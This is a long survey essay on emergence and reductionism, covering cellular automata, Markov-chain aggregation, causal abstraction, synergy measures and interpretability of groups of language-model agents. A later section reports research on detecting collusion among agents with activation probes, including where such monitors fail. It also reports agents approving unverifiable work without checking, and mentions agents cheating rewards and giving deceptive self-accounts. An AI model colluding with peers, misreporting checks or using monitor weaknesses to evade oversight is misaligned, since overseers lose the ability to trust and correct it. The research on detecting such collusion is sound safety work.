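The strongest claim against reductionism comes from a physics paper, *More Really is Different* (Gu et al., 2008). It studies infinite square lattices of spins in the Ising model, a model that El and colleagues adapted to debating agents. Gu and colleagues chose the interactions between spins so that the lowest-energy arrangement encodes the run of a computer. For a large class of large-scale properties, a general method of calculating the property would also solve the halting problem. No general method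 can solve that problem, so none can calculate these properties. They conclude that a law governing such a property cannot be deduced from the interactions between the spins, and that standard notions of reductionism fail.

That conclusion applies to a reductionism that promises a derivation for every system. It does not affect the claim that the parts and their arrangement determine the whole, since the interactions still determine the lowest-energy arrangement. The theorem also requires infinite lattices. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) explains that on a finite lattice the corresponding properties are connected with NP-complete problems. A slow search will solve these problems, but nobody has found a fast general method. Many lattices are also not hard to solve. For example, Lars Onsager published an exact formula in 1944 for the energy of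 the infinite square lattice when every pair of neighbours interacts in the same way.

### Asking a coarser question

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld made the main reply to Wolfram in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They say the pessimistic argument assumes that a forecaster wants infinite precision, when in practice people want coarse or statistical information. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office. The paths of its roughly 10²⁵ molecules become unpredictable after a few collisions, but nobody needs the paths to work out the temperature.

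They tested the idea on all 256 elementary rules by looking for coarse-grainings, which replace a detailed state with a smaller set of variables. A longer paper from 2006, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, sets out the procedure:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. For every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, run the rule for N steps and record what the middle block becomes.
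3. Give each possible block a label, using fewer labels than there are blocks. This step discards information.
4. Check that the labels of three neighbouring blocks always determine the next label of the middle one. If so, the labels follow a rule of their own, and one step of that rule replaces N steps of the original. If not, try other labels or another block size.

Rule 146 shows how this can turn an apparently random system into a simple one. It makes a cell black if all three cells above it are black, or if only the left or only the right one is. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and labelled a block black only if all its cells were black. Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row one step earlier, and therefore from nine three steps earlier. A block is therefore black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks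 were black before, which is Rule 128. Under Rule 128, black regions shrink steadily from both ends, so we can say exactly when each will disappear. But we learn nothing about the disorderly pattern everywhere else.

Sometimes the labels have an obvious meaning. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a car moves forward if the next cell is empty. If each block of two cells is labelled "empty", "one car" or "two cars", the labels follow their own rule and show where the jams are, even though they don't record each car's position inside its block.

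The procedure worked for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, their mirror images, and the colour-swapped versions of all of these. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they lacked computing power, because the number of ways to label the blocks grows extremely fast. With two labels, there are 14 useful ways to label blocks of two cells, 65,534 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) used a search that abandons a labelling as soon as it produces a contradiction. They checked every coarse-graining from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells, and found none for the same 16 rules. It is not known whether larger blocks would work.

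The figure of 240 overstates the result because it includes some nearly worthless successes. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If we label that sequence black and every other block of five white, all the labels are white after one coarse step and remain so. This prediction about a universal system is correct but contains almost no information, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial. Their other coarse-grainings of Rule 110 merge blocks that have the same long-term effect, which leaves 63 of 64 labels for blocks of six and 2,965 of 4,096 for blocks of twelve. This somewhat reduces the computation needed to run the automaton but doesn't make it more predictable.

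Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. The design leaves some entries of its rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that a cell keeps its colour in those cases. The automaton then has a coarse version with four labels that never change. The labels show where three kinds of lasting structure are and leave out the complicated activity around them.

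They also described an artificial automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128. The full system is as hard to predict as Rule 110, but anyone interested only in the digits can ignore the letters because the letters never affect them. A group of agents could be similar, with an unpredictable conversation but votes that follow a simple rule. However, agents' arguments often affect their votes, so whether the votes can be predicted without following the conversation depends on how strong that effect is.

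Israeli and Goldenfeld expect coarse descriptions to become easier to find at larger scales. The table of how blocks of cells change grows quickly with block size, but it contains no more information than the small rule that generated it, so it must be full of regularities. In tests on thousands of random rules, they found coarse-grainings more often for rules with more regular tables, though they could not prove the connection. Wolfram had conceded in 1985 that simpler computations may still answer some questions about irreducible systems, so the disagreement is mostly about how many of those questions are worth asking.

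### Which questions about groups are affected

The useful question in the letter game is how likely the group is to settle on M, not which agent will hold which memory in round 12. In the two-word version, each of the 24 agents has 1,365 possible histories, so the group has about 10⁷⁵ joint states. Because that number is finite, the group's long-run odds are decidable, and for large groups the mean-field equation estimates them without following individual agents. Baumann and Starnini likewise predicted the size of cascades without predicting each agent's decision.

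Even when no formula exists, a forecaster can estimate odds by running the group many times. A thousand runs are enough to estimate the chance of an outcome to within about 3 percentage points, however complicated each run is. With agents that write long messages, each run takes as much computation as the real group's conversation. Rare events require the most runs. A one-in-a-million outcome would appear about once in a million runs, so a forecaster who cannot simulate that often needs some kind of shortcut.

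The theorems apply most directly to guarantees. Someone responsible for safety may want to know that a group of agents will never publish a password, whatever its users write and however long it runs. If the agents have unlimited storage, no method can settle this for every possible group. But a designer needs an answer for only one group, and can choose one for which the question is easy. If a separate program blocks every outgoing message that contains the password in any form it can recognise, the designer can prove, without predicting what the agents say to each other, that no such message will get out.

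## When a group has laws of its own

To forecast a vote among agents, we would like a law that gives the odds of tomorrow's tally from today's tally alone. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell stated the exact condition for such a law in Markov chains, which are systems where the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. We can group the detailed states into classes, such as all states with the same tally. The classes form a Markov chain if all states in one class have the same chance of moving to any given other class. The original chain is then called lumpable, and tracking individual agents does not improve a forecast of the class.

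This is the requirement Israeli and Goldenfeld set for their cellular automata labels, extended to systems that involve chance. *Agent Based Models and Opinion Dynamics as Markov Chains* (Banisch, Lima and Araújo, 2011) applied it to simulated opinions.

### Three agents who copy a neighbour

Take three agents with opinion A or B. At each step, chance picks one agent, which copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour.

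Suppose all three agents are connected and only one holds A. The number of A-holders rises to two if the randomly chosen agent is one of the two B-holders (probability 2/3) and it copies the A-holder instead of the other B-holder (probability 1/2). The probability of this increase is therefore 1/3, whichever agent holds A.

If we remove one connection, the agents form a line. When the A-holder is at an end, only the middle agent can copy it. The middle agent is picked with probability 1/3 and then copies the A-holder with probability 1/2, so the count rises with probability 1/6. When the A-holder is in the middle, each end agent can copy only the A-holder, so the count rises if either end agent is picked, which happens with probability 2/3.

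| Position of the one A-holder | Count rises to 2 | Count falls to 0 | Count stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, all connected | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| End of the line | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Middle of the line | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

On the line, the count alone is no longer enough to predict what the group will do, because A's starting position has a lasting effect. A eventually takes over the whole line with probability 1/2 if it starts in the middle and 1/4 if it starts at an end.

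An observer who saw only the count could easily miss this. If A starts with a random agent on the line, the count rises in the first step with probability 2/3 × 1/6 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/3, as in the fully connected group. But if the count stays at one, the holder must be at an end, because the count always changes when the only holder is in the middle. The chance of a rise in the next step is then 1/6, so past counts help predict the next one even though the agents have no memory.

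Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, measure such failures with mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is 1 bit if the first variable settles what was otherwise a coin toss, and zero if it doesn't help. When a random agent on the line holds A, knowing its position adds about 0.31 bits to a forecast of the next count. Atay and colleagues prove that the history of a group variable cannot add more to such a forecast than the detailed state does. If the detailed state adds nothing, the group variable follows a memoryless law of its own.

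### Finer classes

We can repair the law for the line by splitting the class "one A-holder" according to whether the A-holder is in the middle or at an end, and doing the same for a lone B-holder. This gives six classes instead of four, and the condition holds again. Banisch and Lima (2012), in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks*, prove more generally that if swapping certain agents leaves the network unchanged, we can put any two states that differ only by such a swap into the same class.

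The reduction in states depends on how symmetrical the network is. Twenty agents with two opinions have 1,048,576 joint states. If everyone is connected to everyone else, any two agents can trade places, so we only need to count how many hold the first opinion, which gives 21 classes. For two villages of ten, with uniform contact inside each village and weaker uniform contact between them, we need that count for each village, which gives 121 classes. On a line, the only symmetry is reflection from left to right, so the method still leaves 524,800 classes.

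When the condition fails, the count can still give the exact odds of the final outcome, even though it cannot give the odds of the next step. Banisch and Lima pick a random connected pair instead of a random agent, with every pair equally likely. On the line, a lone A-holder in the middle is then twice as likely to gain a follower as one at an end, but also twice as likely to give up A. The two effects cancel, so every agent ends up holding A with probability 1/3 wherever the lone A-holder starts.

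### Which variables work for language models

The majority-following experiment seems to satisfy the condition. If an agent's choice depends only on how many others hold each opinion, and not on their names or order in the list, the count follows its own law. A group of 50 then has 51 classes, one for each possible count, instead of more than a quadrillion joint states. The law would be exact whatever the shape of the response curve, so the tanh formula is convenient but not required.

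If the population in the naming game is well mixed, the number of agents in each of the 1,365 memory states is enough to give the odds of what the group does next. The share of agents now playing M is not enough, because two agents that just played M can have different memories and different odds of playing it again. For 24 agents, counting agents by memory state reduces about 10⁷⁵ joint states to about 3 × 10⁵¹ classes, which is still too many for anyone to write out the exact law. The mean-field equation is manageable because it leaves out chance fluctuations.

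Baumann and Starnini's equations for cascades sort agents by their number of contacts. This resembles splitting the line into middle and end positions, but it is only approximate on an irregular network, because two agents with five contacts each can have quite different neighbours.

### Testing a simple model by intervening

A law for the number of agents holding A may predict correctly when no one intervenes on the group but fail when someone does. When the agents are in a line, setting that number to one has no definite result, because giving A to the middle agent leads to different odds than giving it to an end agent.

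Causal abstraction turns this into a general standard. It requires a detailed model, a simple model, and a map that translates detailed states into simple ones. We intervene on the detailed model, run it, and translate the result. We also translate the intervention, apply it to the simple model, and run that model. The simple model is a valid abstraction if the two results agree for every intervention we consider, including all the detailed interventions that translate into the same simple one.

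In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability. Their main method is the interchange intervention, a stricter use of activation patching. Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two and storing the sum in certain activations. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace those activations with the ones from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 12, the sum of the 9 stored in the second run and the 3 from the first. Ordinary patching often tests only whether the answer changes, whereas an interchange intervention tests whether the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

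Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, apply the same standard to groups. Their simulation places people on a grid, where each is susceptible, infected or recovered. If every infected neighbour passes on the disease with probability α, a susceptible person with k infected neighbours catches it with probability

1 − (1 − α)^k

Dyer and colleagues use simple models that track only the number of people in each condition. These models cannot be exact, because ten infected people in a tight cluster have fewer susceptible neighbours than ten scattered ones. The researchers therefore measure the average disagreement over a chosen set of interventions.

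The intervention was a lockdown, which set α to zero for five time steps. Each simple model was trained in two versions, one on runs without lockdowns and the other on runs with and without them. The most accurate type of model combined standard epidemic equations with a neural network. On tests that included lockdowns, its version trained without them had an error about five and a half times as large as the other's. In one example, that version predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. But it was slightly more accurate on tests without lockdowns, so a comparison on those tests alone would have favoured the wrong version. A law fitted to groups of language models, such as the Ising-type law for opinions, could fail in the same way when someone adds a moderator or removes an agent.

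A low average error can also hide a serious failure. If the average error is 0.1, one intervention in ten could have an error of 1 while the rest have none. Dyer and colleagues let the user give more weight to the interventions that matter most, but this helps only if the user knows in advance which ones those are.

### One standard for both ends of the chain

Researchers can now test circuits and group laws with the same score. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten systems with accepted high-level explanations, and deliberately broken versions of each explanation. One system was a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with weights constructed to rank a list of numbers. Another was a simulation of individual predators and prey, and its high-level explanation is a pair of equations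 for the two population sizes.

They tried more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation. Measures based on matching outputs, correlations or information content did not reliably separate good explanations from broken ones. Causal measures did, but only when they also disturbed the parts of the system the explanation left out. For a circuit, this means changing the neurons assumed to be irrelevant to check that they are. Interchange interventions missed some broken explanations because they check only the final output, not the steps in between.

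A common standard lets us join the links. Suppose interchange interventions showed that a model uses only the margin between the two opinions in a list of votes. Any two lists with the same margin would then produce the same odds, which is the condition required for the count to follow its own law. A finding about one agent's internal workings would therefore justify a law for the whole group, without anyone fitting that law to groups.

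The weak point of a circuit-level explanation is the choice of cases used to test it. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of interventions needed to expose a wrong explanation grows in proportion to the rarity of the cases where it fails. In the naming game, an agent can have 1,365 possible histories, and only one consists of five encounters in which both players chose M. A researcher who tested histories at random would need about 4,100 tests to have a 95% chance of including it. Yet every agent has this history once the group has settled on M. An explanation of the agent could therefore pass many tests and still be wrong about the one case that determines whether the convention lasts.

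Méloux and colleagues warn that a sufficiently complicated map between levels can make almost any simple model pass. Requiring each detailed variable to belong to at most one simple variable reduces this risk but does not remove it. Counting votes is a simple enough map to be safe. A neural network trained to extract "the mood of the group" from thousands of messages would deserve more suspicion, because the network's own computation might produce the pattern credited to the law.

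### Claims without measurements

Most researchers who report emergence in groups of language models apply no standard of this kind. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour. Only a few defined a clear way to measure it, and most described whatever the researchers found notable. One well-known paper describes a simulated town in which a single instruction to one agent led others to take part in complex activities. Another describes a society of agents in the game Minecraft, which its creators ran for a long time before reporting the behaviour they found interesting.

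La Malfa and colleagues object that such reports cannot distinguish coordination from coincidence, or from what a capable model would have done alone. They also present the opposing view, that biologists recognised flocks and ant colonies by observation long before anyone had a metric. This is a fair defence of exploratory work, but observation is less reliable with language models, because they can write convincing accounts of teamwork that never took place.

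Their own suggestion is less convincing. They compare weak emergence to agents that are told to maximise productivity and find a way to cheat their reward, and strong emergence to a new objective that appears spontaneously. But a new objective would still follow from the models, prompts and messages, so it would not be strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense.

### Information that no single agent has

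Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, offer a numerical test. It detects synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. For a group variable V and agents with states X₁, X₂ and so on, they calculate

Ψ = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_j I(X_j,t; V_t+1)

The first term measures how well the group variable V predicts its own next value. The sum adds up how well each agent on its own predicts that value. If Ψ is positive, V counts as causally emergent.

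Suppose two agents each show 0 or 1. At each step, both choose again at random, but the parity of their sum (whether it is even or odd) stays the same. After 0 and 0, the next pair is equally likely to be 0 and 0 or 1 and 1. Let V be the parity. The current parity determines the next, which gives 1 bit of information. One agent's number alone gives no information about the parity, so both single-agent terms in Ψ are zero and Ψ = 1 bit. If the parity persisted only 90% of the time, Ψ would be about 0.53 bits.

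This is compatible with explaining the group by its parts. Anyone who knows both numbers can work out the parity and predict everything V predicts. Ψ compares the whole with each part *taken alone*, while the reductionist claim is about the parts and their arrangement together. Rosas and colleagues say their theory is about predictive power, not whether an explanation exists.

They applied the test to the Game of Life by aiming two moving patterns at each other on a board of 15 by 15 cells. V recorded which kinds of pattern were present at the start and 1,000 steps later. Ψ was 0.58, so the kinds of pattern predicted the outcome better than all the cells did when taken one at a time. In a simulated flock of ten birds, the centre of the flock passed the test only when the birds avoided each other moderately. With no avoidance, the birds circled so closely together that each one already contained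 much of the information about the centre.

### How the choice of variable changes the answer

The parity example has an awkward twin. Suppose two agents never interact, and each picks 0 or 1 at random once and repeats it forever. Their parity persists as well, and neither number alone predicts it, so Ψ is again 1 bit. One of Rosas and colleagues' own propositions also classes this parity as emergent. The same two agents get a different score for each variable we choose:

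| Group variable | Predicts itself | Sum over the agents | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of the two numbers | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| How many agents show 1 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| The first agent's number | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A positive Ψ is therefore no proof that agents coordinate, or even that they affect each other.

A negative Ψ proves just as little. Suppose a population of 24 agents has settled on one letter, with M and Q equally likely to have won. The shared letter predicts itself perfectly, which is worth 1 bit. Each agent's letter predicts it equally well, so the formula subtracts 24 bits and Ψ is −23 bits, even though this is the kind of group convention that Ashery and colleagues called emergent. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the formula counts shared information once for every agent that has it, and they describe a positive Ψ as sufficient but not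 necessary for emergence.

The result also depends on what we treat as the parts. If we describe the first pair of agents by their parity and the first agent's number, we lose no information, but the parity becomes one of the parts, so its Ψ falls to zero. For a group of language models, the agents are an obvious choice of parts. Inside a network, researchers still disagree about whether to use neurons or learned features, and the result could change with that choice.

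Choosing variables has been a problem for other measures too. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel had earlier proposed a framework for finding stronger causal relations at a coarser level. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) explains that the framework's results depend on how one groups the detailed states. Rosas and colleagues define emergence without requiring such a grouping, but anyone who calculates Ψ still has to choose V.

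### Ten agents guessing a sum

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used this kind of test on groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's guesses and did not know the group's size. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

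Identical agents usually fail to make their guesses add up to the target. If the target is 84 and ten agents all guess 8, the total is 80. If they all then guess 9, it is 90. To reach 84, some agents have to guess differently from the rest.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added an instruction for agents to consider what others might guess and adjust their own guess to complement the group. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

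For the main test, V was the group's error, and each agent's state was the difference between its guess and an equal share of the target. Riedl reduced each quantity to "high" or "low" to estimate probabilities from short games. Riedl then compared each group with copies of its own data with blocks of rounds shuffled, to see how large Ψ would be without the real sequence of play.

About 3.5% of the GPT-4.1 groups scored significantly higher than their shuffled copies, fewer than the 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold. The pooled evidence from all 600 groups was nevertheless highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Among groups of the smaller model Llama-3.1-8B, 3.3% were individually significant, and the pooled test found no significant effect. The GPT-4.1 result must therefore come from many groups that each scored slightly high, and it does not identify any particular group as more than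 a collection of individuals.

Riedl also subtracted the typical shuffled score from each real one. With steady trends over time removed, the median difference was 0.073 bits, and it was significantly above zero for all three prompts. But a group can have a positive difference and still have a negative Ψ, because the shuffled scores can be well below zero. Ψ cannot exceed 1 bit when V has only two values, yet the largest difference was 4.88 bits, so the typical shuffled score for that group must have been about −3.9 or lower. These results are evidence that the order of play mattered, which is a weaker claim than emergence as Rosas and colleagues define it.

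The third prompt had a clearer effect on coordination. Riedl measured how much three agents together predicted the group's next error. This was close to zero with the plain and persona prompts and clearly positive when agents considered the others. Agents in that condition also developed the most stable differences in how they guessed. Riedl varied only the prompt, so the prompt must have caused these changes. However, three agents predicted the error no better than the best pair among them, so the coordination did not depend on anything that could be seen only by looking at more than two agents together.

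Synergy itself is harder to establish. A separate test measured what two agents' current guesses jointly predict about their next ones. The result was significant in 37% of the plain groups, 44% of the persona groups and only 18% of the groups told to consider others. When Riedl repeated the test with three levels for each guess instead of two and removed steady trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed synergy, but the groups told to consider others did not (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead used a baseline of simulated agents that mechanically guess the midpoint, only the groups told to consider others showed synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl reasonably prefers this second comparison because it removes what agents would do without any coordination, but which prompt appears to create a genuine collective still depends on the baseline.

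The link to performance is also tentative. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that agents share) predicted success on its own, though groups with more of both did better. The third prompt was estimated to improve performance by increasing synergy, but this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

An intervention would be more informative than another baseline. An experimenter could secretly raise one agent's guess by ten in a single round, rerun from the same history without the change, and compare each of the other agents' next guesses in the two runs. Since the others see only "too high" or "too low", their responses should follow from that feedback and their own past guesses. If a simple model of the group's error predicted the size of the correction whichever agent's guess was raised, the error would have a law of its own. If the correction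 depended on which agent was chosen, the model would need to include the agents' roles, just as a model of the line of three had to include who stood in the middle.

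## Studying the internals of several models together

Rerunning a group with one message changed can show that the message affected the other agents, but not which parts of those agents responded to it. To find that out, researchers would have to examine the activations of several models in the same conversation. Lee and colleagues set out an agenda for this in December 2025. They argue that most existing work documents the failures of groups without finding the internal causes, so a fix that works in one test may fail when the context changes.

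### Following influence from one agent to the next

They focus on two failures. In toxic agreement, agents repeat and amplify each other's harmful statements. In groupthink, pressure to conform leads the group to a worse decision than its members would have made alone.

For each failure, researchers would collect data on the individual agents, the messages between them and the state of the whole group. They would then use methods such as activation patching to find the attention heads, neurons and features that contribute to the failure, and record the results on a "mechanism card". The card would list the responsible components with the causal evidence for each, show how information passes between agents, and include testable predictions, recommended places to intervene and a report of how well the account held up.

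The repair has four steps:

1. Choose the smallest part of the circuit that controls the behaviour.
2. Steer it, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model runs, and check that the behaviour changes.
3. Make the change permanent by training a small number of extra parameters attached to those components.
4. Test the altered model under difficult conditions and in combination with other changes.

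Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an invented scenario in which two agents discuss whether to exclude "Group X" from a forum and gradually move towards doing so. In the scenario, the cause is an attention head that copies the other agent's last harmful word, and weakening the copying in that context prevents the decision. Nobody has found such a head or tested the repair.

The scenario is plausible, since induction heads do copy earlier text, but the tracing would be harder than it appears there. Because only text passes between the agents, researchers would have to measure how an internal change alters the probabilities of different messages, then how each message alters the receiving agent's activations, and repeat this for every turn. A head that copies harmful words may also copy a peer's useful correction, so researchers would need to test the repair on groups where agents should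 follow a peer.

### Groups that communicate in words

Text also has the advantage that people can read it. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of language models are unusual in being both complex and open to inspection. A cell in a cellular automaton is easy to understand because a small table gives its behaviour. A language model is far more complicated, but researchers can read its messages, ask it why it acted, and look at the notes and files it leaves for others. In TerraLingua, a simulated society, agents have limited lifespans and leave artefacts that later agents use. An observer agent called the "AI Anthropologist" reconstructs the society's history from these artefacts and the logs.

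When agents communicate only in text, a complete log contains everything one agent could have learned from another. Researchers have no equally readable record of what passes between two layers of a network. But the log doesn't show why an agent gave in to a message. Najarro and colleagues warn that agents' accounts of their own behaviour can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend checking them against other evidence, including activations.

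We may also be able to read a group's messages without being able to predict what the group will do. In the Game of Life, every cell is visible, but nobody knows how to work out what the R-pentomino, a five-cell starting pattern, will become without running the simulation.

### A probe on every agent

Reading the log is least useful when agents coordinate without recording it. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such coordination in the agents' activations. In their basic task, a committee of four agents voted between two options. In half of the 100 runs, they told two agents to steer the vote towards a particular option and let the two confer privately first. They trained a linear probe to distinguish the colluders' activations from those of honest agents, then used it to score every agent in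 a new run.

The next step is to turn the four scores into one decision about the group. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever any agent's score exceeds a threshold that 5% of honest agents exceed by chance. If the scores are independent, four honest agents will set off the alarm in 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of runs, and ten will set it off in about 40%. The threshold therefore has to be set for the whole group.

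The monitor also doesn't know which agents are colluding, or how many. Four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more, and ten agents can form 1,013. If one colluder has a very high score, the highest score is the best evidence. If several colluders each have a slightly raised score, an average works better because the random errors partly cancel. Rose and colleagues know of no statistic that is best in every case, and think it likely that none exists.

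One of their statistics assumes that two of the four agents are colluding and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. For scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7. If an unfamiliar topic raised every score by 1, the maximum would rise from 2.0 to 3.0 and might cause a false alarm, but the difference would still be 1.7. Another statistic doesn't use the probe and instead measures how similar the agents' activations are. Like synergy, this similarity can't be measured in one agent alone.

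Rose and colleagues tested five statistics on four models with public weights. They scored each statistic by the chance that it ranks a run with collusion above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On committee tasks from subject areas left out of the training data, scores reached 1.00 for every model. They then applied the same probes to a blackjack game in which the experimenters told two of the four players to coordinate covertly. The best statistic for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples from the committee task, identified 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

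These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the best statistic differed between models and tasks, and someone monitoring a new group would have to choose one in advance. The method also performed worse on six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code and reporting news. On those tasks, with Llama-3.1-70B and a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best statistic caught only 38% of the colluding groups. If 10 groups in 10,000 were colluding, such a monitor would catch about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. The 38% is itself a rough estimate, because the test included only 36 runs without collusion.

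### Collusion that nobody asked for

All of those colluders were following instructions, but Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on pairs of agents that were supposed to check each other's work. A software bug cut the messages short, so neither agent could see enough to verify anything, but some approved the work anyway. The researchers classed 229 of 480 rounds as collusive.

The three statistics based only on the probe's scores did no better than guessing, at 0.49 to 0.51. The two that used the agents' full activations reached 0.64 and 0.73. So the probe, which had learned to recognise instructed collusion, carried over only partly to this case. It is also unclear how much the agents colluded. They mentioned coordinating in only 2 of the 229 rounds, and Rose and colleagues say that some may simply have shown poor judgement.

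Even an accurate probe would not explain how the agents came to collude. We know the cause in the committee task because the experimenters supplied it. If two agents in an ordinary group had the same high scores, one might have persuaded the other, both might have reacted to the same document, or each might have reached the idea independently. These possibilities need different remedies, and we could not tell from the scores alone which had happened.

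Rose and colleagues considered a definition of collusion that would have addressed this by requiring that an agent would not have taken the harmful action if a message had been removed. They chose a weaker definition, based on observed communication and harmful actions, because a monitor usually can't rerun a conversation without a message. They plan to try this in the committee task, where it is possible.

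### Features in the text of a strategy game

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation in more detail than a single score does. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (ICLR, 2026) used one to study the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. They trained Qwen3-235B to play by rewarding it for gaining territory, and collected 6,400 game records from two training runs, one successful and one not.

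Yan and colleagues passed the text of the games through Gemma 3 and used the autoencoder to record which of Gemma's features became active. Because the autoencoder was applied to Gemma's activations rather than Qwen's, the features served as labels for the text. Changes in how often they appeared showed how play had changed during training. For example, players increasingly adopted the persona of Napoleon.

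To test these labels, the researchers asked a language model which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without a description of the supposed change. Descriptions based on groups of related features significantly improved its accuracy in 26 of 29 cases. Descriptions based on single features did so in 9 of 20, and those written by a model that had summarised the games did so in 3 of 14. People benefited less. They did better with 7 of the 12 feature-group descriptions tested, and one description lowered their accuracy by 28 percentage points.

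The features did reveal some useful facts about training. One feature, which tracked the command that ends a phase of the game, separated the successful run from the unsuccessful one at the sixth training step, three steps before their rewards diverged. Other features showed that the agent had begun sending duplicate messages, which earned a small reward, and writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward.

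Yan and colleagues also added ten of the behaviours they had found to the prompt of an untrained model playing France. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They report p = 0.006 for ten games in each condition, but the published averages and spreads give a p-value slightly above 0.05 for that number of games. The reported value fits 20 games in each condition. The result also concerns the success of one player rather than the behaviour of the group.

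Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they left causes and model internals largely untested. Their method can show that a group's conversations are changing, but finding the circuit responsible would still require examining Qwen's internals.

### Steering agents one at a time

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, intervened inside the model whose behaviour they were studying. They offered 40 agents running Llama-3.3-70B a choice between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of a larger prize. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would switch to the gamble when the prize passed 100 tokens. The agents switched at about 125, so they were somewhat averse to risk.

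Strengthening two features related to risk lowered the switching point to about 50, and weaker settings gave intermediate values of about 75 and 65 to 70. The effect of prompts was harder to control. Telling the agents to be "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made them gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens. But in a different game, worked examples in the prompt gradually raised the lowest offer that agents would accept from about 10 tokens to 40, so the effect of prompting is not always abrupt.

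The 40 agents answered without interacting. Fan and colleagues focus on individual traits because, they say, these are the foundation for studying groups and organisations. Their method could help with studying groups, because gradual control over an agent's responses would let researchers calculate how a group should change at each setting and test the prediction.

### Steering agents that interact

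A limited search up to December 2026 found no study that derives a group outcome from a circuit inside the agents or changes a group outcome by altering an identified circuit in interacting agents. Some studies come close, such as *Mind Your Own Role* (2026), which investigates whether directions in a model's activations correspond to team roles and whether steering along them can keep collaborating agents to their own roles. By contrast, *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) changes the information network that connects identical agents, without altering their internals.

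The closest match is *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), in which groups of three agents talked for up to 1,000 rounds with no assigned topic. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their text soon stopped moving further from its starting point. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, covered a wider range of meanings.

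One possible cause of the convergence was the agents' tendency to agree with each other. Kong and colleagues tested this in groups of Llama-3-8B agents by steering the activations at layer 20 away from sycophancy. This reduced the measured tendency to comply by 58%, but the range of meanings did not widen. The result is evidence against sycophancy as the main cause, though the remaining 42% might still have been enough to produce the convergence.

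Kong and colleagues suggest that induction heads are another cause, because they keep bringing back phrases from earlier in the conversation. They replayed transcripts through Llama-3-8B and examined 759 cases where an induction head could continue an earlier sequence. In 61.1% of them, the model's top prediction was the earlier continuation. The heads' retrieval of old sequences also became modestly stronger as the conversation went on.

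This evidence is correlational, since a conversation that was becoming repetitive for some other reason would also give induction heads more to retrieve. To test the explanation, the experimenters would have to disable these heads while the agents were talking and see whether the conversation became more varied. They would also need to check that it still made sense. When Kong and colleagues trained agents to produce more diverse output, separate conversations differed more from each other, but only because the agents were repeating different nonsense.

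A single model that kept reading its own output levelled off in a similar way, so the convergence may not depend on interaction. A circuit that explained the convergence might therefore explain something one model does alone.

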